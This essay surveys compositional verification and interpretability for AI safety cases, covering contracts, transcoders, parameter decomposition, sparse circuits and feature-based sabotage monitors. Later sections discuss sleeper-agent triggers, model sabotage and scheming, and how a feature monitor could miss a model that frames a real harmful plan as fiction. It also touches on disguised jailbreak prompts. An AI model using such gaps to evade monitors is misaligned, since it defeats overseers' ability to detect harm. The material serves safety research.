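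A contract guarantees nothing when its assumption is false, and this can matter a lot. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided TaxiNet's test pictures by lighting and found that it judged the aeroplane's direction correctly in 91.25% of the bright ones but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the risk that the aeroplane would stray too far from the centre line over two stretches of taxiing, given that it probably started in the right place. The risk was at most 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling the pictures gave 31%, which is badly wrong for both.

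Watson and colleagues used measured error rates here because a contract doesn't measure how unsafe a system becomes when a part violates it. But their method has a similar weakness, since someone still has to list the conditions that matter and supply pictures of each. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes an algorithm that helps find such conditions. In a study of automatic landing, it could discover conditions that might make a vision-based system unsafe, such as a sun low on the horizon. Another approach is to monitor assumptions while the system runs. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combined monitors for separate assumptions into one estimate of whether a proof still applied, and successfully predicted safety violations in two case studies. Neither approach suits an assumption that an attacker is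 trying to break in a way nobody has thought of.

Establishing the guarantee is just as hard. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes the ideal division of labour. Engineers derive a specification for the network from the safety property of the whole system. A specialised solver then checks the network against the specification, and a theorem prover checks that the specification makes the rest of the system safe. But Watson and colleagues note that such solvers can handle only camera networks of modest size. Language models pose a further problem, because nobody can define in logic what counts as helping with malware.

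Engineers can fall back on testing, but then each contract holds only with some probability, and the shortfalls add up. If part A keeps its contract with probability at least p₁ and part B with probability at least p₂, Vin and colleagues' rule guarantees that both do so with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If three descriptions are each right on 99% of inputs, the rule guarantees that all three are right on at least 97%. With a hundred such descriptions, it guarantees nothing. The same calculation quantifies Wentworth's worry about ten thousand researchers with a circuit each. If every description must be right for the whole to be safe, and each is right on 99.99% of inputs, the rule guarantees nothing about the network. All the descriptions would be right on about 37% of inputs if their errors were independent, and on as many as 99.99% if the errors all fell on the same inputs.

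Engineers often assume that parts fail independently to get a lower estimated failure rate, and for AI systems this can be a serious mistake. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one language model handed its work to another. When both were copies of the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Suppose that a writer and a reviewer each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. With the measured overlap, both fail on about 9.5%, so the reviewer is almost useless as a safeguard. Using a different model as the second agent reduced the overlap, but choosing one from a different company made no further detectable difference.

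The two copies passed each other only the handoff, so inspecting it would not have revealed the problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a remedy that works without looking inside either model. They calculate the lowest overall success rate consistent with how often the parts succeed together. For one four-stage pipeline, recording fourteen of these statistics instead of ten raised the guaranteed success rate from about 25% to 41%.

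Finally, a contract can fail if one part affects another by a route that the contract doesn't mention. In ScenicProver, engineers declare each component's inputs and outputs, and the programming language prevents the component from using any others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats interfaces as something to verify in their own right and calls the step from local guarantees to a system guarantee the central challenge. Nothing enforces the interfaces between functional parts of a transformer, so a planner inside one could read the customer's message directly from the residual stream. Trying every possible record would then no longer test the planner exhaustively.

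Even a proper interface can carry information that its label doesn't describe. Suppose the shop accepts prices that are correct to within a penny or so, and training has led the reader to write £50.00 for polite customers and £49.99 for rude ones. The reader still satisfies its contract, but rudeness can now change the planner's decision, and a researcher who had worked out that this field holds the price would have no reason to suspect it. Ruthenis is probably right that cooperating modules need a consistent format, but training rewards only the consistency they need to work together, which doesn't guarantee that the format means what we think it means. A researcher could detect this particular code by changing the price by a penny and checking whether the decision changes.

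### When explanations of the parts combine

A contract covers one property at a time, while interpretability researchers usually want a more general explanation of what a network does. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) ask in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* when explanations of the parts combine to explain the whole. They accept Wentworth's starting point that complete knowledge of the low-level components can leave a network's behaviour opaque. They answer with category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things compose.

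They describe a model in two ways. Its syntax, S, is a diagram of boxes joined by wires. Its semantics, C, consists of the functions that the boxes actually compute. A mapping ⟦·⟧ takes each box to its function and preserves the wiring, so that two connected boxes correspond to one function applied after the other. An explanation in human terms, H, can then come from either direction. I_S assigns an explanation to each box in the diagram, and I_C assigns one to each function on the basis of its behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues require the two to agree:

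I_S = I_C ∘ ⟦·⟧.

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes, because both routes through it give the same result. Suppose a researcher labels the planner's box "applies the thirty-day rule", but someone who looked only at the planner's behaviour would describe it as "refuses anything over £200". The routes then give different results, and the explanation fails. The condition excludes labels that nobody has checked against behaviour. It also excludes accounts of behaviour unconnected to the parts that produce it.

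It doesn't exclude empty explanations. As Gauderis and colleagues point out, describing every box as "a mathematical function" satisfies the condition perfectly. They therefore add a stricter one, compositional faithfulness, which requires that we can rebuild each explained part from its explanation. If I_C* is the mapping that rebuilds a function from an explanation, and d measures the distance between two functions, then every explained box f must satisfy

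d(⟦f⟧, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε.

When ε is zero, connecting the rebuilt parts reproduces the original network. With any larger tolerance, the inequality limits the error in each part but not in the whole. Suppose two parts in a row each have an error of at most 0.01, and the second multiplies its input by 1,000. The final error can be as large as 10.01. To limit it, we'd also have to know how strongly later parts amplify small differences. For Simon's buildings, we knew this from contraction.

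Much also depends on the researcher's choice of d. Gauderis and colleagues note that one can measure the distance over ordinary data or over data from interventions, and that only the second makes the explanation causally faithful. Either way, the measure does not cover inputs missing from the data, such as the year that triggered Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents.

The framework also doesn't guarantee that a good explanation exists. Gauderis and colleagues look for the shortest explanation that is faithful enough by rearranging the network into simpler parts that compute the same thing. Whether people will understand those parts depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, roughly that the most important behaviour of an intelligent system is understandable to humans. None of their theorems assumes it. They also warn that dividing parts further makes the wiring diagram bigger,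 and that nobody can follow all the interactions in an enormous one. This is Wentworth's objection as one side of a trade-off: simpler parts need more wiring, so a decomposition is worth having only if the simplification outweighs the added wiring.

In practice, they say, interpretations leave some components unexplained, and the faithfulness condition then applies only to the explained ones. If the shop's researchers explained the reader and the writer perfectly but left the planner unexplained, their interpretation could satisfy the condition without showing which customers get refunds. Showing that the planner never approves a refund for a purchase more than thirty days old would do more for the shop's safety argument than both complete explanations.

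## Do trained networks come apart into modules?

Engineers built the shop's reader, planner and writer as separate modules. But nobody assigned subtasks to the parts of a trained network, so researchers have to measure whether it has modules and where their boundaries are. The answer depends a lot on whether they divide neurons, activations or weights, and on how they test the pieces.

### Why the obvious parts don't work

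The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts is superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

For example, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads each feature by measuring how far the activations extend along its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which correctly become 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two registers at half its true strength. The features interfere only when they occur together. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so this arrangement can work well nearly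 all the time.

Attention heads are poor units for a different reason, which is that one job can be spread across several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 Small. One head in the second layer attended mostly to the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". But other heads in that layer also attended to recent tokens. A single pair of small pieces of the layer's weights, running through several heads, produced much of this attention, and removing that pair's contribution destroyed it in all of them. Someone who had attributed the job to one head would have missed the part that the other heads did.

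An older line of work looked for modules in the pattern of weights. In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links. They then searched for the division into groups with the lowest normalised cut, which adds up, over all the groups,

(strength of the links leaving the group) / (strength of all the links at the group's neurons).

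Like Simon's condition, this measure compares coupling between parts with coupling inside them. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. But a network can divide more cleanly than a random one and still be far from nearly decomposable. And if each neuron serves many features, a cluster of neurons probably does too.

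### Features and the error they leave

Sparse autoencoders look for the overlapping directions themselves, by writing a layer's activations x as

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ + e(x),

where b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this input, and e(x) is whatever the features fail to reconstruct. Training tries to keep the error small and most of the strengths at zero, and these aims conflict.

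The error can matter a lot even when there are many features. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI researchers fitted to one layer of GPT-4. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced that layer's real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The last 90% of training improves predictions only modestly, so the loss is smaller than that figure suggests, but it came from approximating a single layer.

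A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain but not how the network computes them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) therefore uses transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input using features that are mostly inactive. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

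"Circuit Tracing" (Ameisen et al., 2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder of up to 10 million features. This "replacement model" chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

The replacement model agrees with the original on only half the prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues patch it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a constant. They also record where each attention head attends and hold that fixed. The patched version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but only because of these corrections. They use it to draw an attribution graph, which shows how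 much each token and active feature contributed to later features and to the output.

The constants appear in the graph as error nodes. If an MLP layer outputs 10 in some direction and the features account for 7, the error node supplies the other 3. Nothing in the graph feeds into an error node, so we can't tell what the 3 depended on or what it would have been for a different prompt. An error node is the least informative kind of opaque part, because we know only its output for one input.

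Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of starting at an error node.

| Transcoder (10 million features) | Completeness | Replacement | Average steps from prompt to output |
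|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The two kinds of transcoder are almost equally complete but have very different replacement scores, mainly because errors accumulate along a chain. If a fifth of the influence at each step comes from errors, about 0.8^2.3, or 60%, still traces back to the prompt after 2.3 steps. The same calculation for the separate transcoders gives 0.78^3.7, or 40%, and both results are close to the measured scores. An explanation can therefore account for most of every step but less than half of a long computation.

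Neither score counts the frozen attention as unexplained, although it sometimes hides the most interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but the graph didn't show how the model had matched B with 1945. The graphs also leave out inactive features. The researchers found features that represent being unable to answer a question, and other features suppress these when the model recognises a name. If that suppression leads a model to answer when it shouldn't, the standard graph won't show the suppressed features.

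### Dividing the weights

A transcoder is a new network, made of different functions from those in the original. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing the original weights. It writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece u_c v_cᵀ responds to one pattern, v_c, in the incoming activations and writes one pattern, u_c, to the output. Δ is whatever is left, so the sum is always exact. The goal is for each input to need as few pieces as possible.

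The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, took a lot of computation because every component was as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition introduced the small pieces above and tested them by removing random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 version also searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. An auxiliary network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each token. If a piece has importance 0, the researchers should be able to remove all or part of it, together with any other unimportant pieces, without changing the output.

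The words "any other" are essential. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so someone who removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would conclude that neither mattered. But removing either one alone changes the output, so both matter. The requirement also rules out a decomposition with one made-up piece for each training example, each giving the right output for its own example. Together, these pieces would reproduce all the training data without revealing anything about the network.

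Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of their model's weight matrices in this way, all except those that convert tokens to activations and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which the decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, about 2%, were important for any one token. When they repeated the process with between half and four times as many pieces available, the number in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect the network and not just the researchers' settings, although it doesn't rule out that another decomposition would do as well.

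The table shows how well the model predicted text when the researchers ran it without Δ and with some of the pieces removed. The loss is the average negative log probability the model gives the true next token, so lower is better.

| What runs | Loss | Training compute needed for an ordinary model to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important pieces, with random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
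| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 means the typical probability of the right token falls by about a fifth. So 2% of the pieces account for most of the network's performance on each token, but the other 98% together still contribute something.

In a standard comparison, this method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy. The advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained both to match the model's final output. They also acknowledge that they haven't explained the computation. Their graphs show how strongly one part influenced another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

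In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look for only the pieces of a network that handle chosen inputs and, by design, leave everything else in one large, opaque component. For CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, they extracted a working submodel from a four-layer transformer using about 7% of the computation that a full decomposition had required. This reduction makes it more practical to work on larger models. But if the chosen inputs are English requests for malware, the opaque component may contain another way to produce malware from requests in other languages.

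### Training a network to be separable

Researchers can also change how they train a network so that it is easier to divide. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other neuron fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When they removed a circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task dropped severely.

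The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. But its four main components have 41 connections, so 32 lead outside the circuit. A circuit for counting nested brackets uses only four of its channels' 283 connections. These circuits are therefore separate only with respect to their tasks, since most of their parts' connections serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the nodes kept the same meaning across all the training data.

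*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, unlike the weights of Pythia-70M, a dense model used for comparison.

However, Gao and colleagues estimate that a separable, sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

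They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They propose building such a sparse model for a narrow area, such as deception or refusal, to support safety cases. For some purposes, an alternative that takes fewer resources is to train a model so that its dangerous knowledge is confined to one removable part, but the rest of the network remains as tangled as before.

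### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

A decomposition that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for the researchers to list most of the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

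They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each formula, and tested them by swapping activations between inputs. For example, if A is 1 and B is 0, "A or B" and "not both" are both true, so the output is 1. Replacing the activations for "not both" with those from a run in which A and B are both 1 makes that step false, so the output should change to 0. They found 159 assignments of steps to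 neurons that passed every such test, including some for each formula. One researcher could therefore say that the network checks whether A or B is true, another could say that it checks for A without B, and both explanations would pass every test.

Bigger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with formulas. Training one network to compute several functions reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. That may be encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that large language models may not have this problem,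 but ask anyone who thinks so to explain why.

Whether having several explanations matters depends on what we want to do with them. If we only want to know the network's output for the four possible pairs of inputs, any of them will do, though we could also run the network on all four. But an engineer who disables one of the 85 circuits may leave another working, and a monitor on one circuit may miss what the others compute. Explanations that give the same output for every tested input may also differ on an untested one.

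Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation needs only to support prediction and control. For a network of useful size, nobody can list the rival explanations and confirm that they agree about a given prediction or change, so people would have to test it on the network itself. If they could confirm that agreement, the pragmatic reply would be hard to object to.

### When the stand-in works differently

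Researchers study transcoders and pruned circuits as proxies, hoping that the original network works the same way. But many different computations can give the same output. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note with preliminary results, gives a very simple example.

The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, handling each number separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on random lists, and the transcoder learned the same method. Olah then trained a second transcoder on data in which 5% of the examples were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. This transcoder developed a feature that responded to that list and produced the whole answer at once. The answer was right, but the original network handles that list like any other, so anyone who studied the transcoder would wrongly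 conclude that the network's first output depended on its second and third inputs.

Adding a penalty for not matching the original's responses to small input changes largely solved the problem in this example. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because some of their responses are side effects of superposition.

A proxy can also lack a step that the network takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes logic networks that perform a computation in several steps, while the transcoder represents it as a sum of single steps. The usual pressure to keep few features active encourages this. Suppose a network first computes whether a purchase is late, then combines the result with whether the item is faulty. A cross-layer transcoder might have one feature for "late and faulty" that feeds directly into the decision. An engineer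 who wanted to change the thirty-day limit would find no step for lateness in the transcoder, although the network has one. The same study found preliminary signs that, in real language models, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. The short paths that gave cross-layer transcoders their better replacement score may therefore be partly an artefact of the transcoder.

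Pruned circuits have a similar problem, because pruning can create a circuit for something the model never learned to do. Drori, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with simple English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

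In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it couldn't have been relying on the second method, but many of the pruned circuits were wrong almost every time. Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training, and notes that replacing removed activations with averages instead of zeros might have given more faithful, though larger, circuits.

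Experiments on the original network can expose some of these differences. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in their patched replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but the squared error was about 40% of the size of the effect, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking influences. Their predictions of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

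Even an accurate proxy may be unreadable. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* reports tests of transcoders on seven networks that process sound. The best transcoder explained 99.8% of the variation in the next layer's activations, but across the networks, accuracy was barely correlated (0.123) with having features that responded to a single class of sound.

Failing to find a dangerous mechanism in a proxy does not show that the network lacks it. The mechanism may be in the error term, or the proxy may have merged it with something else. It may also respond only to inputs missing from the proxy's training data, such as the trigger for Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents.

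### How separate the parts are, and on which inputs

Simon's ε has no single value for a trained network. The parts are strongly coupled if we judge by their weights. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research, discusses "interference weights", which arise because many features share the residual stream. Two features that never interact on ordinary data can still have a large weight between them, just as the three features that shared two neurons overlapped even when only one was present. These weights may do nothing useful, but they could let one feature affect another on an unusual input.

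The coupling looks much weaker on ordinary text. On a typical token, Bushnaq and colleagues' model needed only 2% of its pieces for most of its performance, and removing random fractions of the others did moderate damage. This is a limited kind of near-decomposability, in which the relevant parts change from token to token and the rest matter only a little.

Removing supposedly unimportant pieces of the model can badly damage its predictions in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to remove these pieces, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, whatever the text, would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The two higher values therefore mean that the damaged model was confidently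 predicting the wrong tokens.

These searches changed the network's weights, which someone who can only write prompts cannot do. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that complete resistance is too strict a requirement, since a search can exploit tiny contributions from parts that rarely matter. But the result should worry an engineer who plans to delete many "unimportant" pieces at once and has tested only random deletions.

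The unexplained remainder is just as hard to reduce to a single number. In the 18-layer model, 39% of the influence on the output traced back to error nodes, not counting the frozen attention. In the 67-million-parameter model, keeping only the important pieces reduced performance as much as cutting training compute by 88%. These figures are in different units and come from small models, so we can't average them or apply them to the most capable systems.

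They are also averages over fairly ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues examined a request for password-stealing malware disguised with strange spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like it in training. A remainder of 39% on ordinary prompts therefore doesn't limit how large the remainder could be on a prompt that an attacker has designed to be unusual.

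## What must an explanation deliver to a safety case?

How much the unexplained part of a model matters depends on what someone wants to claim about the model. Developers can make such claims formally in a safety case, a document that other safety-critical industries have used for decades. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), following a Ministry of Defence standard, defines a safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment".

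The shop from the earlier examples could write a short safety case. Its claim is that no refund exceeds £500, and its setting is the present payment system. The evidence is tests of the cap on payments and a wiring diagram in which every payment passes through the cap. The argument is that a payment can't exceed £500 if it has to pass through a working £500 cap. If the shop later gave the planner a second way to pay, the tests of the cap would still be accurate, but the argument would fail because the setting had changed.

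Researchers can use findings about a network's internals in a safety case as evidence, such as "this feature was active in three of 10,000 sessions", or as a step in the argument, such as "the model can't sabotage anything unless this feature is active". They can get the evidence by counting how often the feature is active, but to support the step in the argument, they would have to know something about every other way the model could commit sabotage.

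### Four kinds of claim

Knowledge of internals might support four kinds of claim, and they differ in how much of the network can stay unopened.

| Claim | Least knowledge of the parts that would support it | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The model will behave well in conditions that nobody has tested | How each part that affects the behaviour responds in the new conditions, which usually requires its inner working or a limit on its output | All inputs in the new conditions, or a stated share of them |
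| The model lacks a dangerous mechanism | For every part, either its inner working or a reason why it can't contribute to the danger | All |
| Changing a part removes a behaviour | The part's connections and input-output behaviour, and how the other parts respond once it has changed | All that could produce the behaviour in the stated setting |
| A monitor will fire when it should | That every route to the harmful act passes the monitored part, and that the part gives the signal whenever the act is coming | All that lead to the harmful act |

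A developer who only wants to claim that failures are rare in ordinary use can test a random sample of that use without examining the model's internals. Internals become useful when conditions differ from the sample, as they do when somebody attacks the model. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that developers can only discover them empirically, and he hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all of them systematically. Claiming that all jailbreaks are blocked would be a claim about every prompt, so a record of how the model's parts responded to past jailbreaks wouldn't support it.

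The claim that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism covers every part of the model as well as every input. If researchers have explained 95% of a model's computation and found it harmless, the mechanism could still be in the other 5%. Experiments rarely show that a part is irrelevant, for the reasons given in the discussion of kidneys and hidden triggers. Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by claiming less. If a model has no means of sending email, for example, they can claim that it won't email anybody's passwords, whatever its parts contain.

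A developer can at least confirm from the weights that an intervention took place. But the claim that the targeted behaviour is gone is a claim of absence, and it covers only one behaviour in one setting.

A monitor requires the least knowledge of inner workings, because nobody has to know how the monitored part computes its signal as long as the signal always comes before the harm. False alarms don't make that claim untrue, though too many of them will make people ignore the monitor or switch it off. The monitor also has to be running, and knowledge of the network can't make up for it if it isn't. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on those chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

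### A safety case built on features

One of the few detailed attempts to build a safety case from internals is by Roger Grosse, in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), which appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels, for models that could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. Grosse was concerned with sabotage, in which a capable model deliberately undermines the tests and monitors that are supposed to show whether it is safe. The interpretability sketch is hypothetical, and runs roughly as follows:

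1. Researchers decompose the model's activations into features, with sparse autoencoders or a similar method.
2. They look for features that matter to sabotage by studying what each feature responds to, and which ones become active when they instruct or perturb the model to be misaligned.
3. They classify a feature as being of high concern if it indicates something like the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Features of medium concern are dangerous only in some contexts.
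4. A monitor watches these features while the model is in use. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, inside or outside the company, the developer discontinues the model and rolls back to a weaker one.
5. The model therefore can't sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering the monitor and a detailed analysis of the session.

The features are opaque parts. Researchers would know when each one is active and what happens when they change it, but they wouldn't need to know how the model computes it. Step 5 follows only if the model cannot commit sabotage while the listed features stay inactive. The argument therefore depends on a claim that a mechanism is absent, although its conclusion looks like a claim about a monitor, the kind that requires the least from an explanation.

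Grosse proposed several tests to close the gap. Researchers would steer features to see whether the model behaves differently when it represents itself as being in real use rather than in a test. They would also study model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. If a model organism stops misbehaving when researchers ablate a feature, the feature was necessary for the misbehaviour in that model. In red-blue games, a red team would try to produce a misaligned model that could do harm in a specific context without the blue team's methods detecting it. All of Grosse's sketches assume that the developer never uses the features as a training target, because the model might then learn to do the same things without activating them.

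One reader objected that ablation can't provide the certainty the sketch seems to need. A feature may be necessary for sabotage in every model organism, while the real model sabotages through some other combination of features, or through a mechanism that nobody would describe in terms of features. Another reader replied that the evidence could still be strong. If a feature proved necessary in every one of a diverse, realistic set of model organisms, and researchers had found it with little tuning on them, this reader would be more than 80% confident that it would catch any particular attempt. Catching 80% of attempts would reduce the risk fivefold.

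That seems a fair estimate of what such evidence could be worth, but it depends on finding a feature that meets both conditions, which the same reader thought unlikely. The estimate also covers only a single attempt. If the monitor misses the first attempt because the model organism differs from the real model, it will probably miss later attempts for the same reason.

### Finding a feature that almost never activates

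One difficulty with the rollback rule is that it works only for features that activate too rarely to be found in ordinary data. Suppose a model handles 10 million harmless sessions a day and the developer will accept five false alarms a year. A feature of high concern can then activate in at most about one harmless session in 730 million. If researchers searched a sample of 100 million harmless sessions, they would probably not see it activate even once.

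Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked Grosse how anybody would find them. Sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that occur somewhere in their training data, and the usual ways of labelling a feature need examples of it being active. Goldowsky-Dill listed several places to look, none of them entirely satisfactory:

- Researchers could learn the features from the model as it was before safety training, and hope that they carry over to the finished model.
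- They could record the finished model's activations while it reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly. But a developer doesn't want a model that will take catastrophic actions on instruction, so a well-trained one should refuse.
- They could steer the model into bad behaviour, though it isn't clear that features learned from a steered model would apply to the same model without steering.

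Features of medium concern are easier to study. A model may deceive harmlessly when it plays a dishonest car salesman, and a deception feature learned there might also activate when the model vouches for code that contains a hidden vulnerability. Experiments could test whether it does. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could get enough evidence to consider such transfer likely, but would find it hard to become highly confident. Realistic model organisms would help. Sleeper agents are feasible to make, but it is harder to train a model that schemes in the way people fear a real one might. A developer could also wait to catch a real schemer and study that, which Goldowsky-Dill called risky.

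Grosse agreed that finding these features is an open problem and may not be possible. If single features don't indicate bad intentions reliably enough, the monitor could use circuits, or rules that combine features. For example, it might fire when a feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan is active and the features that attribute thoughts to a fictional character are not.

This rule would prevent false alarms when someone asks for a crime novel. But it would also miss a model that carries out a real plan while representing it as part of a story, so the researchers would have to understand the fiction features well enough to exclude that possibility. Grosse added that the safety case would follow much the same logic if it used circuits instead of features. It would also face much the same difficulty, since a circuit for catastrophic sabotage is also unlikely to run on harmless sessions.

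Other proposals don't examine the model's internals. Another of Grosse's sketches, on AI control, assumes that the model may be malign. Developers would restrict where it can run, have weaker but more trustworthy models check its outputs, and test whether it would do harm in realistic traps. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues sketch how developers could use evaluations to argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. These approaches don't require finding a rare feature, but they need tests that the model can't tell from real use. Grosse listed this as another open problem, and wrote that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

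### What Anthropic has published

A year after Grosse's sketches, Anthropic tried to write a real safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk that Claude Opus 4's own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. The team called it a risk report because it estimated the amount of risk, whereas "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a preset level. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

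Their argument rested on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during such tasks. And it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, although it might still take clearly misaligned actions in rare, isolated contexts.

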